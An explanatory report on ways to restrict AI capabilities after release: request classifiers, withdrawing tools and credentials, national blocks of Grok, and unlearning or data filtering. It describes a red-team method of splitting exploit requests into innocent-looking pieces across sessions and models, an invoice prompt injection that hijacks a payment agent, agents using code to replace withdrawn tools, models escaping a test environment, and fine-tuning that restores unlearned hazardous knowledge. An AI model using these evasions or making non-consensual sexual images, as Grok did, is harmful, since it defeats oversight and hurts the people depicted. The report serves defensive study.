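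The classifiers also got better at telling harmful requests from acceptable ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer tasks that Anthropic had always meant to allow, such as secure coding and fixing known flaws. The classifiers still flagged essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test set, and the model resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 had. Because the new model was more capable, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, and Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 did.

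Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec reports that in early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Fable 5.1 had kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, so if the reductions multiply, biology blocks are now at about 9% of their launch level. On the same assumption, cybersecurity blocks are at about 16% of their level just before Fable 5.1. These are rough estimates because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and at different times.

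Anthropic also says the new safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, much of the latest drop probably comes from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, since just raising the threshold for blocking would have let more attacks through. Penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research remain blocked.

### Why judging single requests can fail

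Some requests look the same whether the purpose is good or bad. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic parts of snake venom. If a vaccine researcher and a poisoner send the same question, a classifier that sees only the text has to treat them alike, however good its training. A user who asks for help with a penetration test can also lie about having the owner's permission, and the model may accept the claim too easily. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

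An attacker can also split a harmful project into parts, but whether this helps depends on how easily the parts can be recognised as harmful. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of a long scientific process where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps is then only about 0.6%, so a longer project favours the defender. This assumes that each request still looks harmful. If the attacker can make every part look like ordinary work, the classifier flags each one only as often as it flags legitimate requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, all ten parts get through about 95% of the time.

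Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, tested this. Its staff spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws and never got a working one from Fable alone. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. But in ten sessions, the testers got useful material by asking for pieces that each looked defensive or educational. In four of those sessions, they ended up with a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

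Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. If that is right, an attacker gained little from the split requests, at least for flaws that were already public. This prediction may not hold for harder targets.

### Judging conversations and accounts, or blocking a wider area

One response is to judge the whole conversation, which can reveal that several innocent questions are leading to something dangerous. The exchange classifier does this to some extent, and testers found serious vulnerabilities in it about half as often as in the design that checked requests and answers separately. But an attacker can avoid this by opening a new conversation for each part of the task, as Trajectory Labs' testers did in one of their successful sessions.

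Reviewing the account's stored records can catch this, but often only after the attacker has some of the answers. If the attacker takes half the parts to another company's model, neither company sees the whole project.

Blocking a wider area avoids these problems, because the system also refuses the parts, whoever asks and however many accounts they use. How much legitimate use this prevents depends on what the parts are. In Trajectory Labs' sessions they included software fixes, tests for those fixes, explanations of common kinds of flaw and small utilities. A classifier that blocked all of that would ruin Fable for programming, which is one of its main uses. The tasks involved in making a biological weapon are more specialised. Most people never ask about virology or molecular design, so Anthropic could block those subjects without affecting most users, while vetted researchers apply for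 an exemption.

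## Can a tool or feature be withdrawn while the model stays in service?

An operator can remove some dangers by disconnecting a tool or feature without changing the model itself. Blocking requests by subject limits what users can ask and what the model writes, but these dangers depend on what the model is connected to. In a chat window a model can only describe a bank transfer, but with access to a bank account it can make one. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that a model with modest abilities of its own can become a powerful agent once software gives it tools, lasting memory and outside resources.

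### How software controls what a model can reach

To use a tool, a model writes a short structured message that names the tool and gives the details, such as the address and text of an email. A separate program reads the message, checks whether the agent may use that tool, carries out the action and returns the result to the model.

An operator can delete the tool from the list that the model receives, which is enough if the model only calls tools on its list. It can also make the program reject calls to that tool, which works even if the model still writes them. Or it can revoke the credential, the password or key that the program uses to log in to the email service or the bank. The service then refuses every request that uses that credential, including requests from a program that an attacker has altered.

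Rejecting a model's tool calls or revoking its credentials works whatever the model outputs, unlike a trained refusal or a system prompt rule, which the model may not follow. Ansari notes that such outside controls can also remain in place after fine-tuning. A company that runs an open-weight model for its own staff can therefore limit the model's tools as firmly as those of a hosted model.

Operators can withdraw other features in much the same way:

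- If the software stops loading an agent's memory, a harmful instruction saved last week no longer reaches the model. Users lose whatever useful things it had stored about them.
- An operator can close the service that lets customers fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues add that it can also retract particular fine-tuned versions.
- Where a separate model makes the images, the operator can stop sending it requests and keep the text service running.
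- O'Brien and colleagues also list shorter context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), forced session resets and limits on an agent's freedom to set itself new sub-goals. These are coarser, since they get in the way of every long task.

### An agent with email, payment and code-execution rights

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, runs a short program to check them against the company's orders, pays them and emails each supplier a confirmation. Partway through a batch of 40, a bookkeeper notices that invoice 18 contained hidden instructions, and that the agent followed them and paid a stranger's account. The company could respond in several ways:

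| Measure | What the agent can still do | State of the unfinished batch |
|---|---|---|
| Make email read-only | Make payments, run code and read more malicious emails | Payments continue, but suppliers get no confirmations |
| Require approval for payments | Everything except complete a payment alone | Payments wait in a queue and go out as a person approves them |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Run code and use data it has already downloaded | The bank and mailbox refuse new requests; the last payment may have gone through without a receipt |
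| Stop this run | Nothing in this run, but other runs keep their full access | It ends at whatever step the agent had reached |
| Stop all runs | Nothing, until someone starts a new run | Every batch ends partway, including the sound ones |

Making email read-only is the wrong measure here, because the attack came in through an email the agent read and did its damage through a payment. Read-only email would suit an agent that was sending out confidential files, but an agent that can open web links can still leak data in the addresses it requests.

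Requiring approval is the best response to this attack because honest suppliers still get paid. But it depends on the bookkeeper checking each payment properly, and a person with 22 payments to approve may stop reading them. The company could require approval only when an account number is new or has changed. If only two of the remaining invoices meet that condition, the bookkeeper has just those two to check. The approval screen should take the account number from the payment request itself, because an agent misled by an email might describe the payment as routine.

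Revoking credentials also stops any program that the agent left running with the same keys. But some services issue temporary passes that work until they expire, even after the key is revoked, so the company may have to cancel those separately. If the agent shares a key with the payroll software, revoking that key stops payroll too. Giving each agent its own credentials avoids this.

Stopping the run ends the exchange between the model and its tools, but a program the agent scheduled earlier may keep running. After a suspected attack, the company should therefore also revoke the credentials. Stopping all runs makes sense if the attacker may have sent the same invoice to every branch and nobody yet knows which agents have read it.

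### Stopping an agent mid-task

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to stop an AI model mid-task. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* reports that he compares advanced models to powerful insiders who might make a mistake or be compromised. To guarantee that an authorised person can stop the model, a company has to put the stop control in the software that runs the agent, where the model cannot override it, and decide who may use it. The bookkeeper in the example saw the problem first but may not be authorised to stop the agent.

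An abrupt stop can cause errors of its own. If the agent has paid an invoice but not yet recorded the payment, the next run may pay it again. If 300 runs are in progress and each spends 2% of its time between those two steps, stopping them all at once would leave about six payments unrecorded. Programmers can guard against this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank rejects a duplicate, and by logging each action before and after it happens.

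Letting the agent finish its current step before stopping it avoids these errors, but is too slow if the agent has been hijacked, so a company needs both kinds of stop. After either kind, someone has to compare the log with the bank's records and try to recover the money.

### Muse Image and public Instagram photos

In July 2026, Meta removed a feature of its image-generation model, Muse Image, that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a new image. Meta had launched the model in its Meta AI assistant on 7 July. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify the people depicted, and that account holders who objected had to opt out. Opting out did not remove images that users had already made, according to OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026).

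Meta pointed to its protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people, but the main complaint was about consent, which a filter on image content can't address. The talent agency CAA, for example, wanted nobody's likeness used without clear, documented consent. By that standard, even a flattering holiday scene would be wrong without that consent.

Meta withdrew the tagging feature on 10 July and said in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that the feature had "missed the mark". The rest of the tool stayed in service, including suggested prompts and the option to sketch changes on a picture. *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (Veiga, 2026) reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had urged its members to opt out, applauded the decision. Meta could have made a finer change by limiting the feature to people who opted in, so that users could still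 tag friends who agreed.

After the withdrawal, users can still save someone's Instagram photo and upload it for Meta AI to edit, using steps explained on Meta's help pages. This takes more effort than typing an account name, which probably deters casual use but not a determined harasser. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much misuse the withdrawal prevented, because the company did not disclose how many images users had made with the feature or how many accounts they had drawn on (PPC Land, 2026).

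### The limits on Grok's image generation

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, X users could ask Grok to alter a photo in a public thread, and Grok would post the result there. Previously, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the image in private and then distribute it elsewhere. On X, they could do all of this with one public request.

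Between 31 December and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated that just over three million were sexualised, including more than 23,000 of children.

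Nolan (2026) reported that on 9 January the company restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This greatly reduced the number of images, but it cut off harmless free users and still let abusive subscribers use the tools. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. According to the statement quoted by DW, it also blocked users from generating such images through Grok on X in places where they are illegal.

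Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, using clothed photos of themselves and one another. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that the chatbot produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, often after the reporters had said that the person pictured did not consent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or near-identical requests, so better safeguards were feasible.

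Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still made sexualised images of real people on X between 19 February and 27 March. In 1,526 of 50,041 public conversations where Grok made an image, or about 3%, they confirmed that a user had asked for such an image and got one. They have no comparable figure from before the limits, so they cannot tell how much the limits helped. The Center's estimate that 65% of images were sexualised is not a fair baseline, because the Center counted images rather than conversations and defined the category more broadly.

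X's block may have pushed users towards edits that it did not cover. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swapping clothes for swimwear, while 14.7% involved changing the fabric, for example to make a dress transparent. Nine users were responsible for 20.3% of the cases, so banning them could have prevented up to that share without affecting anyone else. They could, however, have opened new accounts.

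### National blocks of the whole service

Some governments blocked Grok without waiting for X to fix the feature. Indonesia did so on 10 January, which RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes as the first direct state intervention against the service. Malaysia followed a day later, and then the Philippines.

A national block stops far more unrelated use than a limit on images does. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, Grok generated an image in about 2.5% of public conversations. Blocking the whole service at that time would have stopped about 39 other conversations for each one with an image. People mostly use Grok on X to look up information, check facts and argue. The share of conversations with images was probably higher in early January, when the governments acted.

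A block on all of Grok can also cover the app and website, which X's limits missed. But users can get around the block with a relay service, and it cannot stop someone in another country from using Grok to edit a Malaysian woman's photo.

The blocks also put pressure on X. The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026) reported that Malaysia lifted its block after X confirmed additional safeguards. AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reported that Indonesia restored access "conditionally" on 1 February, after X promised to comply with Indonesian law. X announced its stricter limits after the first blocks, but it was also under investigation in several other countries, so the blocks may not have been decisive.

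X's assurances also did not mean that the problem was solved. Reuters ran its second round of tests days after Malaysia restored access, but the reporters were in the United States and Britain, so their results may not match what users in Malaysia could do.

The European Commission left Grok in service and opened an investigation of X on 26 January. The investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that enforcing existing law might have done more than adding a ban. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its services, but none of its three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk.

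### When something else can do the tool's job

Withdrawing a tool fails if the agent has another way to do the same thing. Code execution is the most common substitute because it is general. If the company in the earlier example removes its agent's email tool, the agent can write a program that sends email, provided the program can reach the internet and find a working login. The agent can also use code to download web pages after losing its browser, or ask a second agent that still has payment rights to make a transfer.

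The company therefore has to restrict the underlying access as well as the named tool. It can run the agent's code on a machine with no internet connection, or one that can reach only a short list of addresses. It can also keep the keys on a separate system that adds them to approved requests, so the agent's code has no access to them. The agent can still check invoices, but programs that need to download something will fail. Such isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

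A person can also take the place of a tool. A chatbot that can no longer run code can still write an exploit, and an attacker can run it on their own computer and paste back any error messages. Withdrawing the tool slows this process but doesn't remove the model's skill. Instructions for growing a pathogen are dangerous as text, so there is no tool to withdraw, and the operator has to block requests on the subject or try to remove the knowledge from the model.

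## Can a capability be erased from a model after release?

Blocking requests and withdrawing tools leave the dangerous knowledge in the model's weights, so a new jailbreak can expose it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen facts or skills from the model. If this works, a successful jailbreak can still stop the model from refusing, but the model can't provide what was removed.

Researchers can now reduce a small model's score on hazardous topics to the level of guessing, with little effect on its other scores. With most methods, though, a little further training brings the knowledge back. The best methods of 2026 do much better, but so far only on small models and against some kinds of attack.

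### Hiding an answer and removing the knowledge

A model can fail to answer a question because the knowledge is gone, or because training has taught it to answer badly on that subject. The two look the same from outside. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, drew the line with an example. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights should look just as they would have if the true year had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody could then work out the year from the weights. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the answer Y and the unlearned weights U(θ) is zero:

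I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess. For example, a model that has lost the founding date can still rule out a date a million years ago.

Unlearning needs two collections of text, a forget set with examples of what the model should lose and a retain set with examples of what it should keep. The forget set doesn't have to cover everything dangerous, because researchers hope the loss will spread from the examples to the rest of the subject.

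### RMU step by step

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which later studies often use for comparison. A language model processes text in layers, and for each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU spoils the activations at an early layer when the text is about a hazardous subject.

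1. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model for reference.
2. They pick a random direction u in the space of activations and keep it fixed throughout.
3. They give the model a passage from the forget set and measure how far its activations are from c·u, a point in that direction at a chosen distance c.
4. They give both the model and the frozen copy a passage from the retain set and measure how far apart their activations are.
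5. They adjust the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce both distances, and repeat this between 150 and 500 times.

Written as losses, the quantities that training tries to make small, the method is:

Forget loss = average over tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖²

Retain loss = average over tokens of ‖h_new − h_frozen‖²

Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h_new and h_frozen are the activations of the two models, ‖ ‖² is the squared distance, and α sets the weight given to keeping other abilities. For the model Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used the seventh layer and set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200.

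Hazardous text then produces activations so large that the later layers can't process them. Li and colleagues had first steered them toward a novice's understanding, but found that the effect came from the activations' size, so a random direction was enough.

Gradient difference, a simpler method, works on the model's output instead. Ordinary training makes a model better at predicting text. Gradient difference makes it worse on the forget set and keeps it good on the retain set:

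Total loss = −(prediction error on the forget set) + α × (prediction error on the retain set)

There is no limit to how wrong a prediction can get, so the first term can keep increasing the error until it ruins the model's language in general. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in its gradient difference models, which had difficulty producing fluent text.

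### How researchers measure success

Most of these studies use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues built with experts for more than $200,000. Its questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The experts asked about knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a step towards it, to avoid publishing a manual for attackers. The first version had 4,157 questions. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports 3,668 in the current version: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

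For side effects, researchers mostly use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of 10. Li and colleagues reported these scores before and after RMU:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
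| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Scores on the hazardous questions fell most of the way to the level of random guessing, and general scores hardly changed. Three earlier methods did far worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that reduced the biology score most still left it at 43.8%, and it lowered the model's MMLU score by seven points.

Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. It scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the benchmark is a fair stand-in for more dangerous knowledge.

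A multiple-choice score is still a narrow measure. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that one training method stopped a model from recalling a harmful answer but not from recognising it in a list. That would count as a failure on WMDP, although a model that can only recognise answers is much less useful to an attacker. A multiple-choice score also gives little evidence of whether a model can carry out a long project.

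### Bringing the knowledge back

Li and colleagues tried an automated jailbreak on Yi-34B with two questions. The jailbreak broke the original model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. But when they fine-tuned another unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. The forget set covers the material the model was supposed to lose, so it was unclear whether fine-tuning had recovered knowledge the model still had or taught it again.

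Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They took facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and trained a model to unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model got those right, the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning, because the retraining had not supplied it.

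Researchers tried RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, with settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than erased them. Guessing would give about 40% on this measure if the original scored 62%.

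The result was different for made-up birthdays that the researchers had recently taught the model. With two of the three methods, recovery stayed below 35%, which is close to guessing. Testing unlearning on newly taught facts may therefore make it seem more durable than it is for knowledge from the original training.

The test can show that knowledge survived but can't prove that it was erased. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

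Che and colleagues asked how little work an attacker needs. They applied eight unlearning methods to a version of Llama 3 and attacked the results, both with prompts and by tampering with the weights or activations. The table gives biology scores for five of the methods, with fluency on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Fluency |
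|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step brought back more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Only tamper attack resistance, which is designed to withstand retraining, resisted the attacks well, but the models treated with it could barely write.

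Fine-tuning can restore a capability even when the training data is unrelated to it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU model on ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. Ten such examples can't teach it virology, so this is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the model.

The older methods still fail in this way. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the methods with the best scores before an attack allowed the most recovery afterwards, and RMU on Zephyr-7B regained 28 points. Some of what looks like recovered knowledge can be the repair of a broken model. In the same paper, one method had damaged a model so badly that its general accuracy was 26%, and the attack raised it to 55%.

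### Why it comes back, and the stronger methods of 2026

Sondej and Yang explain the failures with a simple example. Training a model to be less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris can weaken the link between France and Paris, but it can also weaken the model's processing of the word "capital". They found that unlearning this one fact weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. Most of the change affects general mechanisms that many facts share. An attacker can restore those mechanisms, and with them the unlearned fact, by retraining the model on related text.

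In their experiments, unlearning survived a later attack if it took place before the model's error on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but was usually reversible after that point. Deeb and Roger had allowed a 5% drop in accuracy, which may explain why so little of their unlearning lasted.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, put this in geometric terms. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which reflect features common to many texts, and only slightly along thousands of others, which carry more specific information. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the strong directions. By their approximation, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along direction k after T steps of retraining is

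Recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−a × σ_k² × T)

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that direction and a is a constant. By the time retraining has undone 99% of the change along a strong direction, it has undone only about 4.5% along one with a hundredth of the variance.

The remedy is to leave the strong directions out of the calculation. Sondej and Yang remove them when working out how to change the weights. Xiao and colleagues also remove them from the loss itself, so that training gets no credit for changing them. They combined both steps with a loss that makes the outputs of certain layers as unlike the originals as possible, and ran Deeb and Roger's kind of test on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

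| | Original | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, combined method | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Cybersecurity, combined method | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |

After the attack, the biology score was still about chance, and MMLU had fallen only from 65.1% to 64.5%. This is the strongest durability result so far. Adding the new step also helped on two other models of similar size.

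The result depends on how many directions the method removes. With only two, the biology score rose back to 36.7%. Xiao and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks or compressed versions of the model. Their attack looks for hidden knowledge, but a real attacker could retrain the model on papers that contain the missing facts.

Other work from 2026 used attacks closer to that. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) retrained Zephyr-7B on samples from the forget set itself. With a standard unlearning method, 60 samples raised the biology score from 26% to 63%, about what Li and colleagues had measured for the original model. With an extra defence, the score after the attack was 36%. With a different method, in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), the score rose to 58.4% after 100 steps of fine-tuning, only six points lower than with a basic method. So the defences have improved,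 but unevenly, and all of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that worry governments.

### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) proposed training a new model, with new weights, only on the outputs of the unlearned one. This process, called distillation, is also used by outsiders to copy a model's abilities, but it can copy them selectively. If the unlearned model's outputs never reveal its hidden knowledge, the new model cannot learn that knowledge.

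They first showed that a model can behave as if it lacks a capability and still relearn it quickly. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, then tried to remove the Korean. As the ideal to match, they trained a second model on English only, and they adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs were practically identical to the second model's. When they retrained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. But when they started with a model with random weights and trained it on the same English-only outputs, it then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

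Distillation still made relearning considerably slower when the ideal teacher was replaced with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The drawback is that the operator has to train a whole model again.

To reduce that cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights only partly and then repair it by distillation. The starting point for the repair is

New weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

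When α is 0, nothing changes. As α approaches 1, less of the old model remains, so the result is more durable but takes longer to repair. In tests with languages and arithmetic, the method at its strongest setting was as durable as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computing and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues used Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a mild setting, with α at 0.25. Relearning became slower, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training did. That is plausible, but testing it would require a longer run.

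For a leading model, 60–80% of the original computing would be a huge expense. The method makes more sense for a company that already plans to distil its large model into a smaller, cheaper one. The company can apply unlearning to the large model first and get the extra durability for little more than it already planned to spend.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

RMU left Zephyr-7B's knowledge of college biology and general computer science largely intact, but it also removed introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and defenders need. One cause was the retain set, the text used to preserve the model's other knowledge. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles because text closer to the subject partly retaught what the model was meant to lose, so little in the training protected ordinary virology. When they tried to remove international and professional law, the model's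 score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

The newer methods are more precise. Sondej and Yang use biology text as the retain set for biology and still get durable results. But MMLU averages scores over dozens of subjects, so a fall of half a point could include a large loss in one of them. An operator would have to test the neighbouring fields one by one.

Some skills don't depend on a separate body of facts that can be removed. A model that has unlearned the name of every hacking tool can still find a flaw in a program, because that mostly takes the ability to read code and reason about it. A model without that ability would also be bad at debugging. Li and colleagues therefore expected unlearning to be more useful in biology than in cybersecurity, since some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, has little defensive value.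 They didn't try unlearning on chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit was worth the damage.

Erased facts can also come back through the prompt. A capable model that no longer contains a laboratory procedure may still be able to explain it if the user pastes it in or the model finds it on the web. RMU might block some of this, since it disrupts the model's processing of any text that resembles the forget set. But the model would then also fail to help a vaccine researcher who pasted in the same text. Either way, the operator still needs classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs.

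### Hosted models and open weights

Retraining is the most effective attack, but users of a hosted model usually can't retrain it. They can only send prompts, which recovered far less knowledge than tampering did in Che and colleagues' tests. Unlearning is therefore a useful but incomplete extra layer of protection for a hosted model, even if it only hides the knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that people had already broken RMU with handwritten jailbreaks, although it resisted many automated ones.

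A fine-tuning service weakens this protection, because fine-tuning on even harmless customer data can accidentally undo unlearning. Li and colleagues point out that the operator can repeat the unlearning after the customer's training and before deploying the model.

Li and colleagues suggest giving vetted users the original model, but the operator then has to run two sets of weights. Anthropic avoids this by running Fable and Mythos on the same weights.

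A hosted operator can get a similar effect without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) steers a model's activations away from a subject while it is answering. On Zephyr-7B this lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU from 58.9% to 58.1%. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) runs two small helper models beside the main one, which adds about 20% to the computation when the main model has 10 billion parameters and each helper is a tenth of its size. The operator could presumably turn either method off for approved users. Neither would protect an open-weight model, because whoever downloads the weights can leave out the extra step.

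For open-weight models, unlearning after release mostly comes too late, because people can keep using the copies they already have. Unlearning before release can still help if undoing it takes an attacker real effort. It also has to survive quantization, the rounding of weights that lets people run a model on cheaper hardware. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that removing WMDP knowledge survived quantization much better than removing particular texts.

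An attacker with the right documents can still teach the model the subject again. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tries to address this problem by making a model resist learning a skill it has never had.

### How long unlearning takes

Unlearning methods can run quickly. Sondej and Yang's method needs less than three seconds per fact on one graphics processor, so all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP would take about an hour on a model with 8 billion parameters. *GROM* (2026) reports that its own method takes minutes. Some editing techniques are faster still, but *GROM* found that they struck a much worse balance between forgetting and usefulness on a small forget set.

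Preparation and testing take much longer. The operator has to collect a forget set and try many settings. If an incident reveals a danger that WMDP doesn't cover, someone first has to write questions that measure it. Then the operator has to check that the knowledge stays gone. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) explains that this usually means retraining and quantizing every candidate and rerunning all the tests, and it proposes a measurement inside the model as a shortcut. Finally, the new weights need the same safety tests as any other update, since the change may have altered something else.

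All this probably takes weeks for a large model, while OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. In an incident, an operator would therefore have to block the dangerous requests first and unlearn later. If the unlearning worked, the operator might be able to narrow the block. Distillation would take even longer, so it fits best when the company is training a new model anyway and can also leave the dangerous material out of the training data.

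## Can a model be built so that a capability can later be switched off?

Unlearning is hard because ordinary training mixes a model's knowledge of virology with everything else it knows. A developer can avoid much of this mixing by deciding before training which text the model will learn from and which weights each text may change. It can then know where a capability is stored, or that the model never learned it.

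The developer can leave dangerous text out of the training data. It can confine what the model learns from that text to a reserved set of weights, which it can later remove. Or it can put the capability in a small add-on that the server attaches only for some requests. Researchers have tried all three, with better results than most unlearning methods. But the largest test that built removable parts into a model from the start used a model with 5 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model has.

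### Leaving text out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their software searched each document for terms from a list based on papers about dual-use biology. The strictest filter dropped every document with two or more of these terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version added a classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents it judged harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

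When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer separately, they scored about as well as guessing on the WMDP biology questions. They showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, whereas Che and colleagues had broken most unlearned models in 16 steps or fewer. The 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing costs would not stop a determined attacker, but O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get.

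Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a paper's abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on this test. Adding circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, stopped the models from using the abstracts to answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

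The operator of a hosted model could use this weakness to switch a capability on and off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. The operator could then withdraw the database as it would any other tool. This should work well for looking up facts, but probably less well for research that depends on having learned a whole field.

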